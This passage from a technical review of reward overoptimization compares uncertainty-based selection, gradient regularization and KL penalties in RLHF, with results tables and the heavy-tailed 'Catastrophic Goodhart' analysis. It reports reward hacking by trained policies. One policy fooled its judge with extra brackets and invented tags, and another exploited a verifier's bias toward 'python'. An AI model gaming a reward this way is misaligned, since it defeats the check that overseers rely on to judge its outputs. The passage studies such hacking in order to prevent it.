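Subtracting the uncertainty reduced overoptimization on all three sets. On GSM8K, it raised accuracy at n = 512 by 9.6 points, but selecting the most typical answer without using the reward raised accuracy by 8.8. On the other two sets, selecting the most typical answer worked better than combining the reward with the uncertainty. Most of the benefit therefore came from preferring typical answers, and the experiment provides little evidence that the method corrects specific reward errors.

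Part of the gain may come from filtering out badly formatted answers. Yu and colleagues write that many GSM8K responses contain the right answer but don't present it as instructed, and that the uncertainty score filters these out. Discarding badly formatted answers before ranking the rest by reward would show how much this matters. Their three additional baselines were other sampling rules, and none used a format filter or an ensemble of reward models.

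A more accurate predictor did not improve selection. Predictors with the reward model's full architecture had about half the error of the simplified ones, but selection accuracy at n = 512 was 78.4% to 80.2% with the full architecture and 81.3% to 82.2% with the simplified one. The researchers suggest that a predictor that is too good can also reproduce the features of unusual responses. The reward model's features do matter, because accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9% when the predictor learned the outputs of a random network instead.

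The paper also proves, for a simplified linear model, that caution beats ordinary best-of-n selection by a margin that grows with √(log n). The proof assumes that the reward model is exactly right about a small group of features, that the true reward depends only on those features, and that the predictor's error reflects the remaining features. A reward model that overrates length in typical responses violates these assumptions, and caution would not detect the error.

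### Whether people agree with the gold model

A policy can exploit errors that the proxy and the gold model share, so the gold score may rise while people see no improvement. The risk is greatest when the same model provides both the training signal and the evaluation, as in Ackermann and colleagues' AlpacaFarm experiment, where GPT-4.1 Nano labelled the preferences and then judged the trained policies. The results therefore measure how well each policy matched GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences, including any biases in them.

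Using other models as judges helps only partly, because their verdicts can conflict, as they did for robust Nash alignment. In Zhang and colleagues' test of AdvPO, people judged only the pairs that GPT-4 left undecided.

A stronger test would have people compare responses from the robust and ordinary policies without knowing which is which. The responses should come from late in training, because the gold model may agree with people about the reference policy's responses but not about those that training later favours. About 400 comparisons give a margin of error of 5 percentage points. If the gold model scored the robust policy's response higher in 60% of comparisons but people preferred it in only 50%, a test of this size would show that the gold model overestimated the gain.

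Mathematics problems with known answers avoid the need for a judge, but they measure only correctness.

### Whether the policy is too cautious

A worst-case method can reject a good answer because it is unusual. Suppose an ordinary response has an estimated reward of 0.5, give or take 0.1, and an unusual one has 0.9, give or take 0.6. Their worst cases are 0.4 and 0.3, so the method chooses the ordinary response. If the estimates are right on average, this choice lowers the expected reward by 0.4.

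To check whether the method is too cautious, a developer can collect responses that the reference policy rarely writes and ask people to pick out the good ones. The method is too cautious if it often ranks these below worse but more common responses. When the right answers are known, the developer can compare the accuracy of the responses the method selected with that of the high-reward responses it rejected as uncertain.

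An earlier method limits the χ² divergence from the reference policy. Yu and colleagues call it overly conservative because it treats all unusual responses alike. They found that their own uncertainty score, used without the reward, was slightly conservative at small n. Combining the score with the reward raised peak accuracy on GSM8K from 79.3% to 82.6%, so being conservative did not reduce accuracy there. Preferring typical answers could do more harm in creative writing, where the typical answer may be dull, but these benchmarks don't test that.

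### Gradient regularization, a rival with no uncertainty set

The main method in Ackermann and colleagues' paper addresses reward hacking without estimating uncertainty. Let J be the policy's average proxy reward and ∇J its gradient with respect to the policy's weights. Gradient regularization maximizes

J − γ · ‖∇J‖²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. A large gradient means that a small change in the weights would change the reward a lot, as happens on the side of a narrow peak. The researchers assume that the true reward changes only gradually between similar responses. A steep change in the proxy reward must then be an error, and a policy that settles in a flatter region avoids it.

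Their proof applies to policies that choose continuous actions with Gaussian noise, so it extends to language models only by analogy. The method also can't detect a broad region of responses that the reward model overrates by similar amounts, and the researchers acknowledge that it could steer the policy towards such a region. An ensemble has a comparable weakness when all its members share an error.

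The method adds little to training time. It estimates the extra term by calculating a second gradient at slightly shifted weights. In the runs on mathematics problems, this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

The next table gives Qwen2.5 policies' win rates against AlpacaFarm's reference answers and their accuracy on GSM8K. During training on GSM8K, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that was given the correct answer scored the responses. The accuracy figures come from an exact check of the answers.

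| Training method | AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, 3B | GSM8K, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

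Without regularization, the policy learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented tags, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost nearly all its ability to answer correctly. Gradient regularization did best in every column of the results table. The GSM8K comparison may overstate its advantage over the KL penalty, because the researchers reused the penalty's weight from earlier experiments instead of tuning it for this task. On AlpacaFarm, they tuned each method, and resets did slightly better than gradient regularization with the most accurate of the three reward models.

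In a separate test on Reddit summaries with strong gradient regularization, the proxy reward model was more accurate on the policy's responses after training than at the start. This is direct evidence that the policy moved to a region where the proxy reward is more reliable, at least as judged by the gold model.

The researchers also broke down results on the MATH problem set by difficulty. Between steps 250 and 1,000, training without regularization raised accuracy on the easiest questions from 87.0% to 87.9% but lowered it on the hardest from 15.2% to 14.3%. With gradient regularization, accuracy on the hardest questions rose from 15.4% to 16.2%. The same breakdown would also show whether a pessimistic method maintains average accuracy but lowers it on difficult prompts.

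It is not clear whether gradient regularization would beat an uncertainty set. The paper's main comparisons are with KL penalties, reference resets and unregularized training, not with an ensemble minimum or an adversarial reward function. Yu and colleagues likewise compared caution with other ways of sampling. A direct test would give all the methods the same reward model, compute budget and amount of tuning. The two approaches could also be combined, because gradient regularization works with any reward, including a worst-case one.

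### When a KL penalty cannot prevent exploitation

Comparing policies at equal KL divergence assumes that a policy close to the reference can't do much damage. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this assumption fails if the reward has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Some policies then have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence, while their true reward is no better than the reference policy's.

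Suppose a policy behaves like the reference policy, except that it gives responses with rewards above t with probability 10/t. These responses contribute at least 10 points to its average reward. The table shows the KL divergence for a heavy tail, where the reference policy gives such responses with probability 1/t², and for a light tail, where that probability is e^(−t).

| t | How often the policy exceeds t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
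|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the policy can gain its 10 points from increasingly rare and extreme responses while the KL divergence stays close to zero, whereas with a light tail the divergence stays near 10.

The closed-form solution fails for the same reason. Its normaliser Z(x) is the reference policy's average of exp(r/β), which is infinite for a heavy-tailed reward at every β, so no optimal policy exists. The KL penalty also covers only reward errors Δ for which the average of exp(Δ/β) is at most 1. If the proxy's overestimates have a heavy tail, this average is infinite, and the penalty doesn't cover the true reward however large β is.

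The result is more encouraging for light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as β falls, provided the errors are also independent of the true reward and the true reward has a light tail but no upper limit. They acknowledge that independence probably doesn't hold in practice.

They also measured the tails of two open reward models. In the main test, they used Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat. The scores were roughly normal, which suggests a light tail. Its scores on random text were ambiguous. They also ran an automated search for text with an unusually high reward. Using the best example 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02 points, at a KL divergence of 13.35. These reward models don't appear vulnerable to this kind of exploitation, but they measured the reward itself rather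 than its error, and other reward models could behave differently.

Even with a heavy tail, training may not find the extreme responses. Kwa and colleagues stress that policies that produce these responses are only one way to achieve a high reward, and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They also note that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the problem.

An uncertainty set helps if it contains at least one function with an upper limit, because a policy's worst-case average can't exceed that limit. Bounding only the distance from the nominal reward is not enough. For instance, if every function in the set stays within 2 points of the nominal reward, a response with a nominal reward of 1,000 still has a worst case of at least 998. Capping the nominal reward has a similar effect to including a function with an upper limit. With a cap of 10, a policy must produce top-scoring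 responses half the time to average 5 points from them. If the reference policy produces them once in a million times, this requires a KL divergence of about 6.2.

The correlation-based method of Liu and colleagues protects in a different way, because its penalty depends on the χ² divergence. In the heavy-tailed example, this divergence stays at about 100 in all three rows, so the policy can't lower the penalty for the exploit by choosing rarer responses.

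None of these limits prevents ordinary reward hacking. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the reward never exceeded 1, but the policy still learned to exploit the verifier's bias toward the word "python".

### Use in released models

Published training reports show that developers disagree even about whether to use the basic KL penalty. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 removed it, while Kimi K2's developers kept it. Removing it matters less when a program checks the answers than when a learned reward model scores them.

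Google DeepMind used weight-averaged reward models for Gemma 3, but these don't provide an uncertainty set. Yu and colleagues write that organizations typically train only one reward model per domain because of the cost, which would rule out a full ensemble. Neither account shows that a laboratory has trained a released model on a worst-case objective, although one could have done so without publishing it.
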